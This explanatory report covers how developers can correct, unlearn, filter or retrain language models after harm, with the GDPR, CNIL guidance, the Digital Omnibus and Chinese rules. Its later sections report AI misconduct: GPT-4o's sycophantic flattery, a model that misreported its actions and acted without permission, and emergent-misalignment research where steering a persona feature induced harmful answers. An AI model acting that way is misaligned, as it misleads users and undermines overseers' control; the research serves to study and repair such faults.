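# Correcting or retraining AI models after harm is found: what governance can rely on

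## What can be done to a trained model that has caused harm

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly calculating which word is likely to come next. Developers train these models on very large collections of documents, and some of the harm they cause is discovered only after release. For example, a chatbot may give out a private phone number or accuse a politician of a crime that never happened. A law, a regulator or a court can then require the developer to correct the model, train a new one without the cause of the harm, or take the model out of use. How sensible each demand is depends on what a developer can do to a finished model, which in turn depends on how the model stores information from its training data.

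### From documents to weights

Before training, a model is a large set of random numbers called weights, or parameters. Training software feeds it text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that might come next. The software compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows in the document and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. It then repeats this with more text. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes two models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion weights and was trained on 33 trillion tokens.

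After this first phase, pretraining, the model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. A second phase, post-training, adjusts the same weights to shape the model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's process, which starts with fine-tuning on ideal answers written by people or existing models. The next step is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring system rates them, and software adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely.

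A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights. Each training document changed many of these numbers, and each number reflects many documents. A developer therefore can't delete a piece of information from a model the way a company deletes a customer's row from a database. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) write in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that there is "no way to cleanly identify, target, and delete" particular pieces of information in a model. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025) point out in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* that a fact or concept may not even have a definite place in the training data.

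The file is also far too small to be a copy of the documents. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models, some on random strings of bits. Random strings contain no patterns, so whatever a model retains of them is pure memorisation, and the amount levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. By comparison, one recent model they cite has 8 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 tokens per weight. On ordinary text, the models in the experiments memorised until their capacity ran out and then began to pick up general patterns instead. The largest of them had 1.5 billion weights, about a thousandth of DeepSeek's, so the exact figure may not carry over, but the gap is so wide that this hardly matters.

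Some text does survive word for word, though. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* so thoroughly that nearly the whole book could be recovered from its first few words. Earlier research, reviewed in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), found that larger models memorise more, and that passages repeated more often in the training data are more likely to be memorised. Researchers have extracted rare and sensitive passages, among others.

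### Five kinds of harm

A complaint about a model usually starts from its output, but the same output can have different causes, and the cause determines what there is to fix. For example, if a chatbot states that a named man went to prison, the statement may come from a court report in the training data or from no document at all.

Memorised personal data is the simplest case. If a page with someone's address was in the training data, perhaps many times, and the model can reproduce the address, the developer can at least search the data for that page.

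When a model fabricates a statement about a person, its developer has no original statement to search for in the training data. At the end of October 2025, US senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Google's model Gemma had invented a sexual assault allegation against her, with links to fake news articles. Google replied that it had built Gemma for developers and researchers and had not meant it for factual questions, according to Nusca (2025), in *U.S. senator says Google AI model hallucinated sexual assault allegations about her*. Even if that is so, it does not identify anything Google could remove from the training data.

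Dangerous knowledge comes from documents, but a developer may not be able to say which ones. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) deals with knowledge that could help someone misuse biology or chemistry or attack computer systems. A developer can leave out a given paper on designing viruses, but a general grasp of how to make a toxic molecule is harder to exclude because, as Bogen and colleagues argue, a model can assemble it from patterns across many texts.

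Harmful habits of behaviour often have little to do with any training document. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o sycophantic. It flattered users, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI at first attributed this to a bad combination of post-training changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Pearl (2026), citing a Wall Street Journal report, writes in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that OpenAI cancelled the October 2026 release because the model was not always honest about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission.

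Training a model on unlawfully obtained data is a harm even if the model never produces a bad output. The developer did wrong when it collected the data, and the complaint is that it now profits from a model built on that data. Blocking the model's answers does not address that complaint. For illegal material such as images of child sexual abuse, Bogen and colleagues think removing the data may be necessary but not sufficient.

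### Removal and suppression

Suppose a model has memorised a woman's phone number and she objects. One option is suppression, in which the developer installs a filter that blocks every answer containing the number. Users no longer see it, but the weights still encode it. Another is removal, in which the developer takes every page with the number out of the training data and trains a new model on the rest, so that those pages have no influence on the new weights.

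Removal is the stronger remedy for the weights, but it does not guarantee that the phone number will never appear again. The new model was trained on many other phone numbers and may generate the same digits. Bogen and colleagues list this as one of five mismatches between what unlearning methods do and what policymakers want from them.

A model's failure to output a passage is weak evidence that the passage is not stored in its weights. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared the probability that a model assigns to passages from its training data with the probability it assigns to similar passages that it cannot have seen. With Llama 3.1 70B and books, this comparison could reveal memorisation of passages that nobody could get the model to output by repeated prompting, because the probability of generating them was too low, in some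 cases around 1 in 10²⁷.

The word "unlearning" blurs the distinction further. Marino and colleagues use it only for methods that alter the weights, which excludes filters. Bogen and colleagues observe that researchers now use it for both removal and suppression, and that most of the methods for generative models work by suppression. Many of these suppression methods do alter the weights, but they make the unwanted text less likely without guaranteeing that its source has stopped influencing the model.

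### The possible responses

The table lists responses from the shallowest to the most drastic. The times are rough and mostly cover the operation itself, not the investigation before it or the testing after it.

| Response | What the developer does | Do the weights change? | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Blocks or rewrites answers outside the model | No | At once for a list of blocked phrases; longer for a filter that needs training |
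| Changed instructions or web search | Alters the text or sources that the model works from | No | Hours for instructions; longer to add a search system |
| Return to an earlier version | Puts an older model back into service | Yes, an older set replaces them | About a day |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further on selected examples | Yes | Hours for a small job; weeks or months for a full update |
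| Model editing | Alters one stated fact | Yes, a small part | Seconds per edit, after up to half a day of preparation |
| Unlearning | Trains the model to behave as if it had not seen certain data | Yes | Minutes per run on small research models |
| Retraining | Trains a new model on cleaned data | Yes, all of them are new | Typically weeks to months for a large model |
| Recall | Takes the model out of service | No | Hours or days on the developer's own servers |
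| Model deletion | Destroys the weights | The developer no longer has them | Minutes for one file; longer to find every copy |

A filter can be a plain list of forbidden strings or a second model that classifies answers. Some developers also filter users' prompts. One drawback is that a filter has to recognise what it blocks, so a filter that screens out the woman's phone number must hold the number in some form, even if the model was never trained on it. Bogen and colleagues make the same argument about copyrighted characters.

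Developers can change the instructions in the system prompt, the text they add behind the scenes to whatever the user types. This is quick, but the effect is generally imprecise. Web search lets the model answer from pages it has just fetched, which may prevent a fabrication. It doesn't change the model's weights, so with search turned off the model would give the same answer as before.

The sycophancy episode shows how long two of these responses took in practice. OpenAI finished rolling out the faulty update on a Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took around 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised slower work, including changes to training techniques and additional guardrails.

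When the cause of harm lies outside a model's weights, fixing that cause can be a complete repair. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X. The company blamed an outdated instruction in the system prompt and not the underlying model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the faulty update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched the chatbot off and removed the old code. If xAI's diagnosis was right, the weights needed no repair. Going back to an earlier version of a model works only if that version doesn't have the fault. Such a version existed for GPT-4o, whose fault was a few days old. Going back can't remove a phone number memorised in pretraining, because the number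 is present in every version built on that pretraining.

Fine-tuning can take little work, but a developer serving hundreds of millions of people does not release each adjustment separately. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year, about one every ten weeks, and each combined many adjustments that staff had tested individually.

Model editing is much faster if only the edits themselves are timed. *EtCon* (2025) timed six methods on a model with 7 billion weights and measured between 0.6 and 8 seconds per edit. Its own procedure then adds about an hour of training, because it argues that a fast edit is of little use if it does not last. *FisherEdit* (2026) reports around 200 seconds for a batch of 100 edits, but the preparation took 18 minutes with one method and nearly 11 hours with another.

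Unlearning runs are short too. In *RA²* (2026), the five methods compared took between 2 and 38 minutes on a single graphics processor, and *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports 8 to 30 minutes per target. The full set of training runs for the second paper took more than 500 processor hours, not counting evaluation. Both papers used models that fit on one or a few processors. At four bits per weight, the larger DeepSeek-V4 model would take up about 800 gigabytes, ten times the memory of the processor in the *RA²* tests, so these times should not be treated as a forecast for a commercial system.

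All of those figures are for approximate unlearning. Exact unlearning guarantees that the targeted data have no influence left, by retraining only the affected part of a model. It works only if the developer organised the original training for that purpose, and Bogen and colleagues note that existing models such as Meta's Llama 3 405B cannot be adapted afterwards. For those models, only retraining from scratch can guarantee removal. How much this helps depends on the harm. It may help a lot with dangerous knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi observe that users can rapidly undo unlearning by fine-tuning an open-weight model, while leaving the material out of pretraining resists this better. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that the advantage over the best later fixes is more than a factor of ten. But an allegation that the model fabricated has no source document to leave out.

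Recall and deletion target the whole model and don't correct what caused the harm. Google took Gemma out of AI Studio, its website for developers, within days of Blackburn's complaint. Android Authority reported that developers could still reach the model through Google's programming interface, so the withdrawal was partial even on the company's own servers. A developer cannot withdraw or delete copies of an open-weight model on other people's machines. Courts and regulators have mostly considered deletion for models built on unlawfully obtained data.

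Speed and availability are therefore poor guides to whether a response suits the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Highlights from FPF's July 2025 Technologist Roundtable* reports that experts who met data protection regulators stressed that how well each technique works depends on the goal. A filter that satisfies the woman with the phone number does nothing for an author whose books the developer pirated. For each kind of harm, anyone drafting a rule has to decide which of these responses they can assume a developer is able to carry out.

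## What erasure and correction rules ask of a trained model

Europe's main law on erasing and correcting personal data, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since 2018 and is older than today's chatbots. Its drafters had customer files, search engines and marketing databases in mind. It gives people rights over their personal data, meaning any information relating to an identifiable person. They hold these rights against the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. When the data is used to train a model, the controller is normally the developer.

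### Rights written for databases

Under Article 16, a person can demand that the controller correct inaccurate data about them without undue delay. Under Article 17, they can demand erasure on several grounds, such as that they have withdrawn their consent, that they have successfully objected to the use of the data, or that the controller had no right to use it. The controller can refuse if, among other things, it needs the data to exercise freedom of expression and information. Under Article 19, a controller that corrects or erases data must tell everyone it has disclosed the data to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

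The exception for disproportionate effort covers notifying recipients. Articles 16 and 17 have no such exception for the correction or erasure itself, probably because nobody expected one to be necessary. A database doesn't need one, but with a large language model, Article 17 taken literally could require a developer to spend months training a new model because one person objected to one line of text.

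Article 16 is even harder to apply when the model has fabricated the statement, since there is no record to correct. Article 19 works only if the controller knows who has the data. A company that runs its model on its own servers has few recipients to notify, but the publisher of an open-weight model may have many and not know who most of them are.

### Whether a model contains personal data at all

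These problems disappear if the weights do not contain personal data, because the rights would then cover the training documents and the chatbot's answers but not the model. Hamburg's data protection authority took this position in a July 2024 discussion paper on large language models. It argued that training breaks text into tokens and keeps only statistical relations between them, so the finished model holds no record of any particular person. The authority knew that researchers had extracted personal data from models, but doubted that this proved storage in the legal sense and noted that such attacks can take disproportionate effort.

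On this view, people can direct erasure and correction requests at a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not at the model's weights. It also follows that a company may lawfully use a model even if the developer broke the law when training it, because whatever was wrong with the training data is no longer in the model. A data protection authority would therefore have little basis for ordering anyone to retrain or destroy a model.

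The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, rejected the Hamburg position as a general rule in December 2024. In Opinion 28/2024, which the Irish regulator had requested, the Board said that authorities must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract the data of people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain it by querying the model, on purpose or by accident. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The Board also accepted that an authority may go as far as ordering a developer to erase a model it trained unlawfully, if that is proportionate.

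The Board has the stronger argument. A compressed file contains no readable words, but it still holds the document. The *Harry Potter* extraction by Cooper, Lemley and colleagues makes it hard to maintain that a model holds only statistical relations between fragments. But Hamburg is probably right about most individuals. Someone whose name appeared once among trillions of tokens may well have left nothing that anyone could retrieve.

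The legal meaning of memorisation under the Board's test also differs from the technical one. A computer scientist may count a passage as memorised even if nobody could ever get the model to output it. A regulator applying the test could reasonably conclude that the risk of anyone obtaining the passage is insignificant, and the person concerned would then have no right to have it erased.

In November 2025, two courts ruled within a week of each other on a similar question in copyright law and reached opposite results. In London, the photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its complaint about the training itself because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. That left the High Court to decide whether the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country.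 The court held that a model that does not store the photographs, and never has, is not a copy of them, even if the developer copied them during training.

The music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which OpenAI's models reproduced largely word for word in response to simple prompts. The company argued that its models reflect what they have learned from the training data as a whole and do not store particular texts. The Munich Regional Court disagreed and held that the lyrics were fixed in the weights, even though they existed there only as probabilities. The court considered their presence in the model a reproduction, separate from the one that occurred whenever a user received the text.

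The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the courts had different facts. The London judge worked on the basis that the weights did not store Getty's images, while the Munich judges had evidence of the model outputting the lyrics. A model memorises some works and not others, so whether it contains copies may depend on the work. Neither ruling settles the matter, since the High Court gave Getty permission to appeal on this point in December 2025 and the Munich judgment was not final when delivered. Neither court was interpreting the GDPR, but a regulator who regards a memorised phone number as data held in the model can use the Munich court's reasoning.

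### France: retrain if proportionate, otherwise filter

The French data protection authority, CNIL, follows the Board and sets out what developers should then do. Its *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026) starts from the premise that large language models generally contain personal data, so people can exercise their rights over the model as well as the training data. The guidance is not law, but CNIL can investigate and fine developers.

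The developer first has to find out whether the model contains anything about the person who complains. CNIL recommends testing the model with a set of carefully chosen prompts, because it does not think that developers can generally find this out by examining the weights. It also lets the developer ask the person for prompts that they think reveal the data. The developer must also check where an answer came from, since a chatbot may have found the information through a web search. If the tests are inconclusive, the developer should tell the person that the model may have memorised their data.

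This leaves much of the work to the person complaining. Someone who has seen a chatbot give out their address can supply the prompt, but a person who only knows that the developer scraped a page containing their medical history has much less to offer.

Once the developer has found the data, CNIL regards retraining as the most effective remedy, because it erases or corrects data "at the heart of the model". CNIL lets the developer remove data from the training set as requests arrive and retrain periodically, rather than after each request. The GDPR gives a controller one month to respond, which it can extend to three if requests are complex or numerous, and CNIL mentions the extent of the retraining as a possible reason for extending. Training a large model can take three months, and few developers would schedule a training run around erasure requests. CNIL therefore allows them to use filters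 until the next retraining.

After retraining, the developer has to supply the new version to its users, if necessary with a contract that requires them to use only an up-to-date version. CNIL also wants developers to encourage anyone with an older version to delete or replace it. For Article 19, it recommends that those who share training datasets provide them through an interface, or at least log downloads, so that they know whom to notify. It also considers it good practice for the licence to require re-users to pass on the effects of erasures and corrections.

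Retraining on cleaned data requires the original data, but CNIL does not insist that developers keep it. A developer that cannot identify the people in its dataset need not store the dataset just to answer their requests. There is a good privacy reason for this, since the GDPR discourages organisations from keeping data they no longer need. But this means a developer can lawfully become unable to use the remedy that CNIL ranks first. CNIL has relaxed its position on records of where data came from. *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), an earlier version of CNIL's guidance, required developers who scraped the web to keep the addresses of the pages. In the 2026 version, this is one possible method among others.

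If retraining is disproportionate, whether for now or permanently, CNIL recommends filtering the outputs. This option is also missing from the 2024 version, which required developers to consider retraining unless it was disproportionate and suggested no substitute. The developer must show that the filter is effective and robust, by which CNIL means that users cannot circumvent it. Few filters would meet that standard if a regulator applied it strictly.

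CNIL prefers filters that use general rules to detect and mask personal data in any answer over filters that rely on a blacklist of people who have complained. A blacklist is itself a sensitive file that needs protecting. It can also reveal who is on it, because the model's answers about those people will differ noticeably from its answers about everyone else.

A developer may refuse a request altogether if the burden outweighs the person's interest. On one side CNIL puts the sensitivity of the data and the danger of disclosure. It mentions people whom a model falsely accuses of a crime or describes as dead. On the other side it puts the cost of a remedy in computing, money, staff and environmental impact. Two of its examples show where it would draw the line:

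- A public figure asks a developer to erase them from a large language model that correctly describes the offices they hold. Retraining would be very expensive, so the developer may in principle refuse.
- A model for insurance companies, trained on real cases, reveals how much money a person received in settlement of a claim. The developer must in principle offer a solution.

Both results seem sensible, but the examples are easy because the harmless data is in the expensive model and the sensitive data is in one built for a single industry. CNIL does not say what should happen when a general-purpose model with hundreds of millions of users has memorised one private person's diagnosis. Under CNIL's criteria, the developer could probably avoid retraining but would still have to act, which leaves a filter. Filtering, which CNIL treats as second best, is therefore likely to be the usual remedy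 for the largest models. CNIL warns that this may change as unlearning improves, and that developers will then have to grant requests they can refuse today.

### The Digital Omnibus: avoid, remove or protect

EU lawmakers are now considering whether to put a similar compromise into the GDPR itself, for sensitive data. Article 9 prohibits the processing of what the GDPR calls special categories of personal data, which include information about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Anyone who trains a model on large amounts of web text will collect some of it, whether they want to or not. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an exception for developing and operating AI, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. A new Article 9(5) would attach conditions to it. The wording appears in the Council of the EU's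 *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a working draft for the member states, and takes the developer through three steps:

1. The developer takes technical and organisational measures to avoid collecting or otherwise processing sensitive data.
2. If it nevertheless identifies such data in its training, testing or validation datasets, or in the model, it removes the data.
3. If removal would take disproportionate effort, it must "in any event" protect the data, without undue delay, from being used to produce outputs and from reaching third parties.

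An accompanying recital (an explanatory paragraph that precedes the articles of an EU law) gives as its main example of disproportionate effort a case in which removing memorised data "would require re-engineering the AI system or AI model". This is the normal case for a large language model, because guaranteed removal means retraining. In practice, the law would therefore mostly require removal from datasets before training, which is the second step, and allow suppression in models afterwards, which is the third.

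The duty to remove sensitive data begins when the developer "identifies" it, and Article 9(5) contains no express duty to search the model for it. The recital does call for appropriate measures throughout the model's lifecycle, which a regulator could read as including regular tests. Otherwise, a developer could reduce the amount of data it has to remove by searching less.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. It kept the sequence and narrowed the exception. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that training data may contain sensitive data only incidentally and as a residue, and that developers may not collect it deliberately. They must delete what they find or, if that is technically impossible, keep it out of outputs and away from third parties. The Commission's version already contained much of this limit,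 but in the recital, under which the exception does not apply if a developer needs the sensitive data for its purpose.

According to Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, an earlier draft from the Cypriot presidency of the Council had also excluded data collected through prompts from the exception, so a developer could not have relied on the exception for what users type about their own health. Some governments disliked the exception altogether. Latvia, in comments that the Council of the EU circulated, objected that an exception for a single technology undermines the GDPR's principle of treating all technologies alike.

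For ordinary personal data, the Council wants to state expressly that developers may rely on their "legitimate interest" to train and operate AI without asking for consent. People would keep their right to object, which is also one of the routes to erasure under Article 17. The advocacy group noyb replies in *AI* (2026) that this right already applies and that the Council has added no real safeguard. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* argues that the right becomes largely theoretical once a developer has trained a model on someone's data. That is true of removing the data from the model, but a person who objects could still obtain a filter, and someone who objects before training could obtain more.

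The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, published a joint opinion on the package in February 2026. SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that they had serious concerns. They most sharply criticised another Commission proposal, under which information would not count as personal data for an organisation that cannot itself identify the person. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* quotes the Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, as saying that this "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". The two bodies also asked lawmakers to clarify the limits of the exception for sensitive data.

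The definition matters for models because it could revive the Hamburg argument on different grounds. A developer might argue that the GDPR does not apply to the model it holds because it has no realistic means of linking anything in the weights to a particular person. The Council left the definition unchanged but added a provision on pseudonymised data, from which names and other direct identifiers have been removed. Cornelißen explains that such data would not be personal for a recipient who cannot tell whom it concerns, so part of the Commission's idea has survived.

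None of this is law yet, and the three steps could still change or be dropped. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, but the German objections that Rudl (2026) describes in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* concern cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment, not erasure from models. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and only then can the institutions negotiate a final text. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR part, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Parliament's political camps were still far apart in early October.

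### China: further training as a legal duty

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in China. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, and remove it. The provider must also correct the problem through measures such as "model optimisation training" and report the matter to the authorities. That term refers to further training of the existing model, in practice fine-tuning. The article does not require a developer to find the training documents that led to the content or to train a new model without them.

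The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published for comment in April 2023 was stricter. Article 15 would have required providers to filter unlawful content that they found or users reported and, within three months, to prevent the model from generating it again, through further training or similar means. The final version requires providers to act promptly and take corrective measures, but it drops the three-month deadline and the express requirement that the content never recur. This made the rule much easier to obey, because a developer can always train a model further but can rarely promise that no prompt will bring the content back.

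Article 14 is chiefly a tool of content control, and illegal content in China includes political speech that would be lawful elsewhere. For individuals, Article 11 of the same measures obliges providers to handle requests to correct or delete personal information. Article 47 of China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 provides a general fallback for cases where deletion is technically difficult. The organisation must then stop all processing except storage and necessary security measures. An organisation can do this with a backup tape, but a developer cannot leave one memorised phone number in storage while running the rest of a language model's weights. A strict reading would therefore take the whole model out of service, while a lenient one would accept a filter. The Digital Omnibus would settle that question for sensitive data in Europe by accepting a filter.

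### Little enforcement so far

Regulators have rarely applied these duties in actual cases. No European authority appears to have made a developer retrain a large language model in response to an erasure request. US regulators have ordered companies to delete models, but they did so under consumer protection law, not in response to an individual's request. Developers therefore have only CNIL's hypothetical examples to help them answer the most important question under its guidance, which is how expensive retraining must be before they can refuse it.

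Italy came closest. At the end of March 2023 its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there. In April the Garante set conditions for its return. One required OpenAI to let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, have false information about themselves corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI said it could not then correct inaccuracies and offered erasure instead. The Garante accepted this, and the service resumed that month.

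That sequence would be odd for a database, where correcting an entry is normally no harder than deleting it. It makes sense only if "erasure" meant keeping the information out of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI could do that within weeks, but it could not have retrained its models without the information in that time. The first European regulator to confront the problem thus accepted suppression in April 2023, well before CNIL recommended it or the Commission proposed to write it into law.

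In December 2024 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million for training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis, not informing people properly, failing to report a data breach and having no effective age checks. The fine did not require OpenAI to change the model's weights, and the Court of Rome annulled it in March 2026.

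## The case for correcting the existing model

Correction after the fact means any change to a trained model, or to the system around it, short of training a new one. Its main appeal is speed. The Garante's 2023 arrangement with OpenAI gave people relief within weeks, while a new model would have taken months. Defenders of correction want the law to require developers to repair the existing model first, and to train a new one only if the repair fails. They argue that victims need relief in days, that one complaint should not deprive millions of people of a product, and that developers already release corrected versions all the time.

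### Speed, proportion and continuity

Correcting an existing model can stop a harm sooner than retraining can. If a chatbot is giving out a woman's phone number, she wants that to stop this week. Retraining a large model takes weeks or months, and in the meantime the developer must either let the old model keep giving out her number or take it offline for everyone. A failed correction can also be found and redone sooner. A developer that fine-tunes a model can often test the result the same day and try again if the fix failed or broke something else. If it retrains and has overlooked some of the documents it meant to leave out, it may not find out until the new model is finished.

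Someone who favours retraining can accept all this and still treat correction as a stopgap, much as CNIL treats filters. Speed is therefore a good reason to correct the model first, but it isn't evidence that correction is enough.

Divija Kota, a senior product manager at Microsoft, argues that retraining a model is a disproportionate response to one person's erasure request. In *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*, written for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Kota says that privacy teams delete the source data everywhere they store it and exclude the person from future training, but don't retrain models that have already learned from the data. Kota reasons that one person's influence is spread so thinly over billions of weights that a new model would hardly improve their privacy. The argument applies only if the original training was lawful, the request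 comes from a single person, and tests show that the model is not memorising or leaking the data. If any of these conditions fails, Kota would consider a planned refresh of the model.

The condition about leaking excludes many of the people with the strongest complaints. The woman with the phone number doesn't meet it, because the chatbot recites her number. Kota's argument mainly covers people whose data was used in training but doesn't appear in the model's output, and CNIL's proportionality test would probably excuse the developer from retraining for most of them anyway. Kota also writes that unlearning is "not yet reliable or verifiable enough to anchor compliance". However, a developer can guarantee that it will exclude someone's data from future training, and an auditor can check this. So Kota wants to keep the existing model but doesn't claim that anyone can remove the data from it.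 Kota concedes that no enforcement case has tested this position.

Jevan Hutson, who teaches technology law at the University of Washington, appears more hopeful about unlearning. In *On privacy and machine unlearning*, Bracy introduces a conversation with Hutson about how these techniques can add to the tools of practitioners and regulators. This modest claim still allows for retraining where unlearning fails.

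Whether retraining is proportionate also depends on whether erasure requests are considered one at a time or together. In April 2025, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If one in 10,000 of them asked for erasure, OpenAI would have 50,000 requests, and a single training run could deal with all of them. Retraining once for 50,000 people is much harder to dismiss as disproportionate than retraining for one person, especially if the developer was going to train a new model anyway.

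One argument for correcting an existing model is that it fits how companies already work. OpenAI, for example, could have included a correction in its next regular update to GPT-4o and put it through the usual tests. Developers would already know how to comply with a rule that relies on this routine. But such a rule works best for models that developers run on their own servers, where one update reaches every user.

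### The GPT-4o withdrawal

OpenAI's withdrawal of the sycophantic GPT-4o update is the best-known example of a fast correction. Within about four days of the update's full release in April 2025, hundreds of millions of people were using a model without the fault. No regulator had ordered the withdrawal, and retraining would have taken longer.

OpenAI also explained why it had not caught the problem earlier. Before the launch, it ran automated tests, had experts try the model and gave it to a small number of users. The automated tests generally looked good and the users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and decided to go by the users' reaction. It later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), who had found OpenAI's first statement thin, compared the longer one to "a good outage postmortem",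 the report that engineers write after a service fails.

A comparison with large online services helps the argument from continuity, because the companies that run them are used to undoing a bad release, investigating it and changing their procedures. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems such as hallucination and deception block a launch. It had previously used its hallucination and deception tests mostly to track progress. A regulator could ask for the same commitments without knowing anything about the model's weights.

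But the conditions were unusually favourable, because OpenAI still had a version without the fault and users noticed the problem within a weekend. Few people would notice a model that occasionally reveals one person's medical history. The faulty update was also one of the routine updates that the argument from continuity relies on, and it had passed OpenAI's tests. OpenAI removed the behaviour by going back to an older model, so the episode provides little evidence about whether further training can remove harmful behaviour.

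### Training harmful behaviour away

The best evidence on that question comes from a fault that researchers created on purpose. Earlier work had found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on code with security holes made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect by training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked the model trained on bad car advice for ways to make money quickly, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

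The team then tried to reverse the damage in a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The researchers fine-tuned it on correct examples, asked it 44 questions, and used another model to judge whether the answers showed an intent to harm or control people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. After 35 training steps on about 120 examples of secure code, about a fiftieth of the number that had caused the damage, only 0.1% of answers counted as misaligned, which amounted to a single ambiguous answer. The same number of steps on correct health advice, which was unrelated to the original fault, reduced the share to 0.5%.

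Wang and colleagues also have a plausible explanation for why so little training was enough. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad examples. One feature that became more active normally responds to the speech of morally questionable characters. When the researchers strengthened this "toxic persona" feature in the original GPT-4o, the model misbehaved, and when they weakened it in the misaligned models, misbehaviour fell. This suggests that the bad examples mostly strengthened a character the model had already learned in pretraining, and that a few good examples could weaken it again.

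Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found much the same in four open-weight models. Adjusting single features brought misaligned models' rates of misbehaviour nearly back to what they were before the models became misaligned. The same method also made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, which is worrying when anyone can download the weights. The team then searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This strengthens the case for correction, because a developer could hardly remove all such stories from the training data and retrain the model.

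Still, the GPT-4o experiment was an easy test. The researchers knew which examples had caused the fault, the faulty training was short, and the fault was easy to detect. On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some kinds were still above their original level after 180 training steps. The model repaired with health advice also wrote more insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, so the unrelated training had done more to stop the fault from spreading than to remove it.

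Fine-tuning a model on good examples doesn't always help. OpenAI had an internal version of GPT-4o without safety training that sometimes suggested suicide to users unprompted, and fine-tuning it on harmless text written by people made this worse. Wang and colleagues therefore limit their claim to this type of misalignment.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested a much wider range of faults. They had AI agents look for ways to train away ten kinds of bad behaviour, including sycophancy, deception, privacy violations and claims that a given source does not support. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and the models had roughly 2 to 7 billion weights. The researchers rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. For all ten faults,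 the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Anthropic, which supported the research, reports that the methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the fault. It also tried the approach on an early version of its Claude Opus 4.8 model that had not had most of its safety training. In 60 hours, the agents found a set of just over 2,000 training examples that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released.

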